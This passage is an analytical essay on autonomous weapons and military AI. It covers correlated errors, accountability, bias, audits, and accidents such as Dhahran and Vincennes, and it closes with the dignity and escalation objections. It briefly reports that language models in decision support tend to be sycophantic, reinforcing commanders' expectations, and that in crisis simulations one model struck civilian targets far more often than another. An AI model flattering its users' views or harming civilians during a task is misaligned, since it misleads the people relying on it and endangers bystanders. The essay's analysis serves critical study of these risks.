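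Soldiers' conduct can also improve. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, a 2026 review, cites work by Warner and colleagues in which ethics training during a deployment reduced the unethical behaviour that troops reported. Heller doubts that training can go far enough, because no exercise can expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death. Heller also argues that a machine can be trained in far more situations and doesn't need sleep.

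Arkin claimed less than his critics sometimes suggest. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons until they could meet international standards, and proposed using them only in narrow situations alongside soldiers. But he also argued that if they outperformed soldiers, there might be a "moral imperative" to use them.

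### The cost of not using AI

In *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* (2023), Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues apply similar reasoning to decision support. Before an operation, staff officers work through seven steps, from receiving the mission to issuing orders, and do much of the work by hand under time pressure. This makes them prone to errors such as anchoring, where an early piece of information has too much influence. For example, helicopter planners who start with a list of good positions may not look far beyond it. Software could search more terrain, compare rival explanations of the enemy's movements, or detect that a planner is drowsy. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that ignoring such help would be "irresponsible and unethical" because it could increase the risks to soldiers and civilians. They want the software to remain under human control and do not defend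 autonomous weapons.

The paper is right that leaving a tool unused is also a choice that can harm people. If an army owns software that would have revealed a school beside the target and doesn't switch it on, it bears some responsibility for the harm. But the argument holds only for tools that help in practice, and the paper mostly lists promising uses without measuring whether they reduce harm. It also suggests that processing more data may reduce bias, but the reports about Lavender give some reason to doubt this. The argument is strongest for software that can only delay or cancel an attack, provided officers don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that nobody is there.

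Trabucco and Heller turn the moral claim into a legal one. The duty of precautions covers the choice of weapons, so they argue that a state with autonomous weapons would have to use them wherever they spare more civilians than soldiers do. The duty to use them would begin only once someone had shown that they spare more civilians.

### Errors that copies share

An average error rate does not show how the errors are distributed. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each make one decision a day and err independently in 1 per cent of cases. Together they make ten errors a day on average, and between 4 and 16 on about 96 days in 100. A day with no errors would occur about once in 23,000 days (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

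Now suppose 1,000 drones run identical software that fails in 1 per cent of situations, and on any given day they all meet the same situation. On 99 days out of 100 they make no errors, and on the remaining day they make 1,000. The average is still ten a day. An army that tested the drones for a month would have a 74 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *n* agents each err with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the standard deviation of the daily total is

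√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

This gives a standard deviation of 3.1 failures for the independent soldiers and 99.5 for the drones. A correlation of only 0.01 between soldiers' errors would raise their figure to 10.4, and their errors probably do correlate, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours. Trabucco and Heller cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, a bias that would affect a whole platoon at once. The drones will usually meet different situations on the same day. If those situations were unrelated, about ten drones would fail, just as with the soldiers. The danger is that something such as the first snow or an enemy trick creates the same situation along the whole front.

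A second copy of the drone's software is no check on the first, because both make the same mistakes. A person may be a better check. Stadelmann argues in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (2025) that people and machines fail in different patterns even when their average performance is similar.

Independent errors can also be worse than shared ones, as another of Stadelmann's examples shows. Inspection software classifies 95 per cent of images correctly, but some items need 30 images. If the errors are independent, the software will misclassify at least one image for 78.5 per cent of such items (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it always got all 30 right or all 30 wrong, only 5 per cent of these items would have any misclassified images. Engineers can also correct a shared fault in every copy at once, though only after somebody has noticed it.

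### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Human judgment can fail even when several people check the same target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan, in August 2009. His platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for 20 hours, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit other Rangers, wounding one with a bullet and nearly blinding another with a ricochet.

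Three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. If the snipers and gunners knew about the intercepts, they were expecting to see the enemy, and the later reports added much less evidence than they seemed to. Trabucco and Heller cite research showing that expecting the enemy leads gunners to take unknown vehicles for hostile ones.

It is harder to imagine a machine doing what Ramos did next. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, and 17 years later he published an account of what he had believed and why.

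Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he thinks it should only inform the decision, because close combat depends on judging intent and context. The incident supports using such software better than it supports leaving the decision to humans, since human judgment failed. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, so he and Heller largely agree about where machines might be used first. They disagree about whether better technology could ever make machines fit for close combat.

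### Explaining, refusing and being punished

Since soldiers' honest mistakes are not crimes either, Heller thinks gaps in accountability count against autonomous weapons only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) agrees that courts have tried few cases about how soldiers conduct attacks, but denies that this is inevitable. She blames it partly on laws aimed at intended harm and on a lack of political will, both of which governments could change. Judging autonomous weapons by the present gap would therefore excuse further failures of justice.

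Punishment also depends on witnesses reporting crimes, and the survey in Iraq suggests that many would not. Arkin's robot that reports crimes could therefore make soldiers more accountable, provided the army did not control the only copy of the recording.

Soldiers' ability to refuse is a stronger point in their favour. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US troops and fleeing villagers and got some of them out alive. But this protection is unreliable. Many soldiers took part in the massacre, and a court convicted only one of them, Lieutenant William Calley.

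Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) extend the point to lawful killing. IHL permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, and *Programmed to Obey* describes the freedom to hold back as essential to human dignity and to humanity in war. George Orwell used that freedom in the Spanish Civil War when he declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows, and that this would be a reason to object to it even if it never broke the law.

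An army could program restraint into a weapon, for example by making it ignore soldiers who are running away. But programmers would have to anticipate each case, and few would think of a soldier holding up his trousers as he runs. A government could also remove the restraint with an update. It needs many people's cooperation to commit a massacre with soldiers, but may need only a few programmers and commanders to commit one with machines. Soldiers' ability to refuse therefore matters most when those in charge want to break the law, and a machine's low error rate doesn't protect against that.

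### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

Arkin says robots can "assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant" by going closer and waiting longer before they fire. The army using them decides whether they do. A robot has no fear of being destroyed, but the army may not want to lose it, or may choose to attack more often because its soldiers are safer.

Suppose an army's soldiers make 1,000 attacks in a year. Thirty soldiers die, and 2 per cent of the attacks each kill one civilian. The army then switches to drones, which kill one civilian in only 1 per cent of attacks. Because it no longer risks its own people, it makes 2,500 attacks. Its own deaths fall from 30 to zero, but civilian deaths rise from 20 to 25.

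| | Attacks | Civilians killed | Soldiers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Drones | 2,500 | 25 | 0 |

The army could truthfully report that it had halved both its error rate and the combined deaths of civilians and its own soldiers, yet five more civilians would have died. The weapon would therefore fail Simpson and Müller's condition that it reduce the risk to the enemy's civilians. The extra attacks might still benefit civilians if they shortened the war, but the army would have to show that they did.

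There is pressure to attack more often. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite a report that people working with Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System, could approve up to 80 targets an hour. They expect weapons designed for speed and volume to make war more violent, however accurate the weapons are in tests.

### What a fair comparison would need

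A fair comparison would put soldiers and machines in the same situations and count how often each attacks something it should not and how often each misses a real threat. Trabucco and Heller would first divide each legal duty into mental tasks. To spare a parked lorry full of building supplies, for example, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, then that it is a lorry, then that it is civilian, and finally that its load is harmless. Researchers would test soldiers and machines on each task, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which one does better. In 2022 Trabucco and Heller called systematic comparison "completely absent", and in 2025 Bo and Heller were still arguing about whether the human half of the comparison was possible.

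Most of the available figures on human soldiers cannot be turned into error rates, because they do not include how many times the soldiers had to decide whether to fire. For example, *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health*, a study of US soldiers, reports that 80 of 4,645 said they were responsible for a non-combatant's death during one deployment, and 44 for the death of an American or an ally. The figures also vary greatly between deployments. Of the soldiers who said they had killed anyone, 8 per cent reported a non-combatant's death on that deployment, compared with 31 per cent for earlier ones.

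Friendly-fire statistics have the same weakness. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces lost 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, 27 of them to their own fire. That proportion is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few. Heller cites psychological experiments and records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The experiments are useful, but they cannot reproduce mortal danger, and the shooting records do not show whether the targets were lawful.

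The figures for machines are no better. Heller's 2023 article cited a scanner that detects weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Schwarz and Renic traced this number to a company's promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They object that Heller compares flawed people with an idealised machine, while he complains that the critics do the reverse.

Better tests would be expensive but possible. Researchers would need to test each side on about 4,700 different scenes to have an 80 per cent chance of telling an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent at the usual significance level. They would also have to record which errors coincide and count errors separately for each group of civilians, since civilian systems already show large gaps between groups. And they would have to test soldiers and machines together because, Bo argues, their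 errors are often impossible to separate. For example, a mistake may arise because analysts mislabelled the training images and an officer then trusted the software's output.

Even then, the results would apply only to particular users in a particular setting, which is why *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects direct comparisons between human and machine reliability. That is a good reason to run many narrow comparisons instead of a general one, as Heller's test already requires. The test also puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. Some states may have secret measurements that would meet that burden, but the published evidence falls far short of it for any weapon used near civilians.

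## How unpredictability, responsibility and bias affect one another

Who is to blame when an agent attacks the wrong people depends partly on whether anyone could have known who the victims would be. Even a good measurement of how often the agent makes such errors would therefore not be enough to determine who is to blame for them.

### Two agents with the same error rate

Suppose an army can choose between two agents that watch a district and mark people as fighters. Of the 10,000 civilians there, 1,000 are herders who carry long sticks. Both agents wrongly mark 5 per cent of civilians. The random agent's errors follow no pattern. The skewed agent confuses sticks with rifles, so it wrongly marks half of the herders and nobody else.

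| | Civilians | Random agent's errors | Skewed agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herders | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Others | 9,000 | 450 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |

Anyone who has read the random agent's test results can foresee that it will make about 500 errors, very probably between 450 and 550. But nobody can foresee which civilians it will mark, however long they study it. With the skewed agent, people can foresee that every victim will be a herder, though not which herders.

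*Q*, the measure of unpredictability introduced earlier, reflects this difference. For a forecaster who knows only the overall error rate, *Q* is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 with either agent. Learning who is a herder doesn't improve forecasts about the random agent, but it lowers *Q* for the skewed agent to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Zhou and colleagues similarly compare six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, and another's depend on fog. Two others have no simple pattern of failure, so their passengers cannot easily tell which journeys to avoid.

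Testers can easily find the skewed agent's pattern, but only if they record who the civilians were. Suppose they try the agent on 100 civilians and it makes five errors, all about herders. If errors fell at random, the chance of all five falling on herders would be about 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). Coincidence would be an unlikely explanation even if the testers had tried 1,000 ways of grouping people before they noticed this one. A report that gives only the total number of errors would look the same for both agents.

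Blame requires that a person knew, or should have known, what might happen. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on responsibility in teams of soldiers and AI, calls an action reckless if the person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if the person fails to consider probable harm. It excuses people who lacked information, unless they kept themselves uninformed. On these definitions, a commander who has seen the error counts for each group and still sends the biased agent among herders is reckless. An engineer who never thought of counting the errors by group is negligent, and an official who forbids the count can't be excused for not knowing the result.

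Failing to predict that the random agent would mark a particular person is not one of these faults, but someone must still answer for the decision to accept about 500 errors. Zhou and colleagues draw a similar line for liability, based on whether any available, diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers did not.

Bias can make it easier to hold people responsible, but it is worse for the people it affects. A herder has a 50 per cent chance of being wrongly marked by the skewed agent and a 5 per cent chance with the random one. The skewed agent is also easier to make safe. Ignoring marks on herders would remove all 500 of its errors, but only 50 of the random agent's. However, enemy fighters may then start carrying sticks to pass as herders.

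Somebody has to look for the pattern first. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on swarms in crisis management, describes four responsibility gaps distinguished by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. In one of these, the "active responsibility gap", no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent a harm. The skewed agent falls into this gap if nobody is assigned to count its errors by group. The gap is wider when herders have no way to complain to the army, because then nobody outside the army can report the errors either.

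Measuring how models behave can also make people responsible for choosing one over another. In the crisis simulations described earlier, Llama 3.1 struck civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini 2.5. Drinkall argues that choosing a model therefore means deciding how much legal and moral risk is acceptable. An officer who picks Llama after reading those results cannot claim to be surprised by its higher rate of civilian strikes.

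### A known error at Dhahran

In 1991, a US Army Patriot battery with a systematic error of this kind failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The error did not involve unfairness to any group.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer stored a number that was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

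*Machine Failing* reports that technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch. They did not treat it as urgent, because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Because a systematic error disabled the battery, rather than a random electrical fault, the specialists can be asked why they waited.

The question of who was responsible has no complete answer, because no one had all the relevant knowledge. The specialists understood the error but misjudged how crews used the system. The crews knew how long they had been running it but did not know how dangerous that was. Finding a systematic error makes people responsible for it only if the finding reaches someone who can act on it.

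### How a change of setting hides bias

An audit can miss a bias if the errors for each group change with the conditions. Suppose auditors test an agent on herders and townspeople, half of them by day and half at night.

| | Herders wrongly marked | Townspeople wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 6% | 2% |
| Night | 2% | 6% |
| Whole audit | 4% | 4% |

The audit finds no difference between the groups. If the army then flies only by day, herders are three times as likely as townspeople to be victims of an error. The auditors' arithmetic is correct, but they averaged over two conditions that the army does not use equally.

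The auditors could have counted separately for day and night, but an agent may respond to conditions that nobody thought to separate. They would also need a large sample of each group for every condition they separate. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that passing a benchmark demonstrates certain capabilities only under specific, controlled conditions. This applies to tests of fairness as much as to tests of accuracy.

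Bias can also cause surprises. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, warn that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable outcomes. The skewed agent would surprise an army that had tested it in a town without herders and then moved it to the countryside, even though the agent's rule had not changed.

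A decision-support system can leave its commander open to surprise by the enemy in the same way. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in the Indian *USI Journal*, argues that such systems may detect an unexpected event but rank it too low for the commander to see. For example, if a system ranks 1,000 reports by how well they fit the enemy's usual methods and shows only the top 20, it will leave out a report of tanks in a supposedly impassable forest. The article adds that language models tend to be sycophantic, adjusting their answers to what the user seems to want, which would strengthen the commander's existing expectations. It does not measure how often these problems occur.

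### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians have a formula that separates systematic error from unpredictable error, and it is tempting to read the first as injustice. Suppose software estimates how many people are in a building from a drone's image. Let *y* be the actual number and *g* the average number in buildings that look the same. Let *f* be the software's estimate, which depends on the images that engineers happened to use for training, and *m* the average estimate over many versions trained on different sets of images. Then

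average of (*y* − *f*)² = (*g* − *m*)² + average of (*f* − *m*)² + average of (*y* − *g*)²

The three terms on the right are the squared bias, the variance and the noise. The formula comes from writing *y* − *f* as (*y* − *g*) + (*g* − *m*) + (*m* − *f*), squaring it and taking the average. The cross terms average to zero because the first and last brackets each average to zero and are independent of each other.

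If such buildings hold 60 people on average and the versions estimate 50 on average, the squared bias is 100. If the versions' estimates have a standard deviation of 8, the variance is 64. If the actual numbers have a standard deviation of 6, the noise is 36. The expected squared error is the sum of these three, 200. More training images mainly reduce the variance. Only new information, such as a heat sensor that distinguishes buildings that look alike, can reduce the noise.

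Statistical bias is different from moral bias. Engineers often accept a little statistical bias to greatly reduce variance, and an estimate that is ten too low for every building treats no group worse than another.

A system can also be unfair without being statistically biased. Suppose a block of flats and a group of tents each hold 60 people, and the software's estimates of the number of people are right on average for both. Its training data included few tents, so its estimates for them have a standard deviation of 10, compared with 5 for the flats. The commander calls off any attack if the estimate is 50 or more. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the estimate for the flats falls below 50 about 2.3 per cent of the time and the estimate for the tents about 16 per cent. The people in the tents are about seven times as likely to come under attack, only because the software is less predictable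 for tents.

### Remedies that work against each other

Once the army learns that the skewed agent confuses sticks with rifles, it can retrain the agent on local pictures of herders. Retraining may remove the bias, but old test results no longer apply after any software update, and the agent might now mark farmers carrying hoes. Persi Paoli and colleagues list adaptiveness among the features that make it hard to assess whether a military system is trustworthy.

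Frequent changes can nevertheless make software safer. *Machine Failing* attributes several accidents to the "waterfall" method of development, in which soldiers don't try a system until it is too late to change the design. It contrasts this with Kessel Run, software that the US military used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run's developers worked in short cycles with feedback from users. But people have more opportunities to correct a mistake when planning an airlift than when choosing a target.

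Updates can also go wrong during installation. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth, still running the old code, contributed to a loss of more than $400 million in under an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes this as a change made without adequate testing. An army that updates 1,000 drones near a front line could easily end up with several versions in use, and investigators would have to establish which version was running on the drone that fired.

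A sensible compromise is to retrain in batches, test each version before release, and block the agent from marking herders in the meantime. Engineers can check this simple rule quickly, provided they have a reliable way to recognise a herder.

A weapon with a fixed rule to attack anyone carrying a long, thin object near a rocket launcher is easy to predict, and investigators can find out who wrote the rule. But it would attack every herder with a stick who walked past, not just half of them. Herders who knew the rule could leave their sticks at home, but the army would probably keep it secret because enemy fighters could leave their rifles behind too. Freezing a learned system can also preserve its biases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning from James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear weapons, that training on human data builds the biases of states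 and designers into weapons.

A human approver may introduce errors as well as catch them. In a scenario from *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), a warship's radar system assesses an approaching aircraft as harmless, but the captain believes it is attacking and opens fire. The paper attributes this to the captain's bias and suggests that such bias undermines the purpose of teaming people with machines.

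According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. An operator who sees only the random agent's marks has no evidence that one is less reliable than another. An operator who knows about the sticks can reject the skewed agent's bad marks, but a rule in the software can do the same. A human approver is therefore most useful for errors that a person can see but that are hard to write a rule for, such as marking a child who is playing with a toy gun.

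If an approver lacks those things and lets an error through, people may blame the approver for a design fault, which makes the approver a moral crumple zone. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage, long before any operator was involved.

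### Safeguards and past accidents

Past accidents offer a way to test which safeguards matter, but only by asking what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

| Case | What apparently went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The crew took an airliner for an attacking fighter | A display that made it obvious whether an aircraft was climbing |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Patriot's clock error grew the longer it ran | Installing the patch or restarting the computer |
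| US Navy F-18, 2003 | A false track, automatic mode and an ambiguous order led Patriot to fire | Keeping Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| USS *John S. McCain*, 2017 | The crew lost track of which console was steering, and the ship hit a tanker | Testing the controls with ordinary crews |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Friendly fire, with the weapon in dispute | Depends on which weapon fired |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | A drone exploded near a petrol station | Not sending it into a city |

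The answer for Dhahran is unusually firm because engineers understood the cause and had already written the fix. But the patch would only have let Patriot aim properly. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds the system hit during that war, so nobody can be sure the patch would have saved the 28 soldiers.

The *Vincennes* case is less clear. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. An article in Lawfare gives automation bias as a primary cause of the disaster. Other researchers, as described earlier, say that the crew wrongly rejected the system's information. *Machine Failing* attributes the disaster to the way the Navy and its contractors developed the software. The first account suggests training crews to doubt the system, while the second suggests training them to trust it. The display in the table would help in either case.

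Sometimes even the basic facts of an incident are in dispute. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, most early accounts blamed a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, but anonymous sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Better identification software in the Patriot might have prevented the incident if the Patriot was responsible, but would have made no difference if the piloted jet was.

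Studying a single accident also leaves out any harm a safeguard would have done on other days. Keeping Patriot in semi-automatic mode in 2003 would probably have saved the F-18. But Patriot also engaged nine ballistic missiles in that war, and a slower response might have let one through. In 1991, one missile killed 28 people at Dhahran, whereas the two mistaken shootdowns of 2003 killed three.

The available cases are unrepresentative. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of AI incidents mainly outside the military, warns that public records over-represent severe outcomes and rarely include failures that organisations caught or never noticed. Near misses do occasionally become public. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) cites a CNN story that an AI-assisted US intelligence report wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons.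 The military was preparing to intercept the ship when someone detected the error. Evidence that checks work consists mostly of errors caught in time, which armies have little reason to publish.

Showing that a safeguard was missing is generally easier than showing that it would have been enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) found this when it scored past cyber operations, and one hypothetical operation designed to comply, against a threshold for meaningful human control. All the past operations fell short, and would have done so even if every score had been 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The hypothetical operation passed, but failed when its scores were lowered by 0.05.

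None of the six military accidents in the table reveals a bias against a group of people, and investigations of single accidents rarely could. If the skewed agent led to the death of one herder, investigators would find that the herder was carrying a stick that looked like a rifle. They would discover the bias only by counting errors across many cases, including ones where nobody died.

### Whether these are the root challenges

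Calling unpredictability, responsibility and bias the "root" challenges implies two doubtful claims: that no deeper problem causes them, and that solving them would answer the other main objections to autonomous military agents.

Opacity aggravates all three challenges but does not explain them, because each can occur without it. It makes behaviour harder to predict and bias harder to find, and Persi Paoli and colleagues note that it can hamper investigations into alleged violations of IHL. It also leads directly to another of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gaps, in which people cannot explain a decision to others. But Harpy, as described earlier, is unpredictable without being opaque. A written rule that treats all men of military age as fighters is openly biased, and a fully understood weapon that fails through a rare, random fault may leave nobody to blame.

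Delegation is a stronger candidate for a common cause. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* discusses Thomas Hellström's (2012) argument that people assign responsibility to whoever made the decision, so handing decisions to a machine makes responsibility harder to assign. It adds that institutions have more incentive to blame their machines as the machines become more capable. Delegation also explains some unpredictability, since armies delegate partly to deal with situations they cannot foresee. It does not explain bias, because officers who pick every target themselves can still assume that young men are fighters.

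The problem of responsibility is less fundamental than unpredictability and bias. If people could predict everything an agent would do, whoever sent it would know whom it was going to kill and would usually meet the conditions for blame, so much of the philosophical problem would disappear. The practical problem would remain, because a government could still refuse to name the people who launched a drone.

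The claim that solving the three would answer the other objections fails more clearly. Suppose an agent is perfectly predictable and fair, and a named commander answers for everything it does. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, would still ask whether it can ever be acceptable for a machine to decide independently to kill someone. One version of the objection from human dignity runs as follows:

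1. Killing a person is compatible with their dignity only if another person has considered whether to kill them.
2. When an autonomous weapon picks out a person, nobody has considered that person.
3. So the killing violates their dignity, even if it is lawful, foreseen and fair.

The first premise would also condemn much artillery fire, since gunners rarely consider the individuals they kill. Limiting it to weapons that pick out individuals would imply that killing everyone in a trench with a shell is more respectful than using a drone that picks out one armed soldier, which is hard to believe. A defender might reply that gunners at least decide to attack the people in the trench, but a commander who launches a drone at the same trench decides that too. The argument therefore faces serious objections, but better tests, audits and chains of command do not answer it. It applies only to weapons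 that attack people, not to guns that shoot down missiles.

The risk of escalation also remains, and solving one of the three challenges could increase it. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies, describes "first-strike instability", in which fast, precise weapons that put few soldiers at risk give each side a reason to attack before the other does. It reports that this instability can persist even as AI becomes less brittle and more transparent. Suppose a government thinks a surprise drone attack has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its rival's missiles. It may hesitate because the rival could retaliate with the missiles that survive. If better testing raises the government's confidence to 95 per cent, it has less reason to wait, and the rival, knowing this, has more reason to strike first.

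Some escalation comes from unpredictability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites Chris Meserole's warning that a crisis would be extremely hard to calm if one state mistook another's AI accident for an attack. The state that thought it had been attacked might not believe an explanation that the other could not support with evidence, or a promise that the accident would not happen again. More predictable and explicable systems would help with this danger but not with the incentive to strike first.

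*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the risk of more wars or killings among the main arguments against autonomous weapons, and suggests that the greatest threat may come from criminals and other non-state groups. These groups would also benefit from reliable weapons, and an army's rules about who is responsible for an attack would not bind them.
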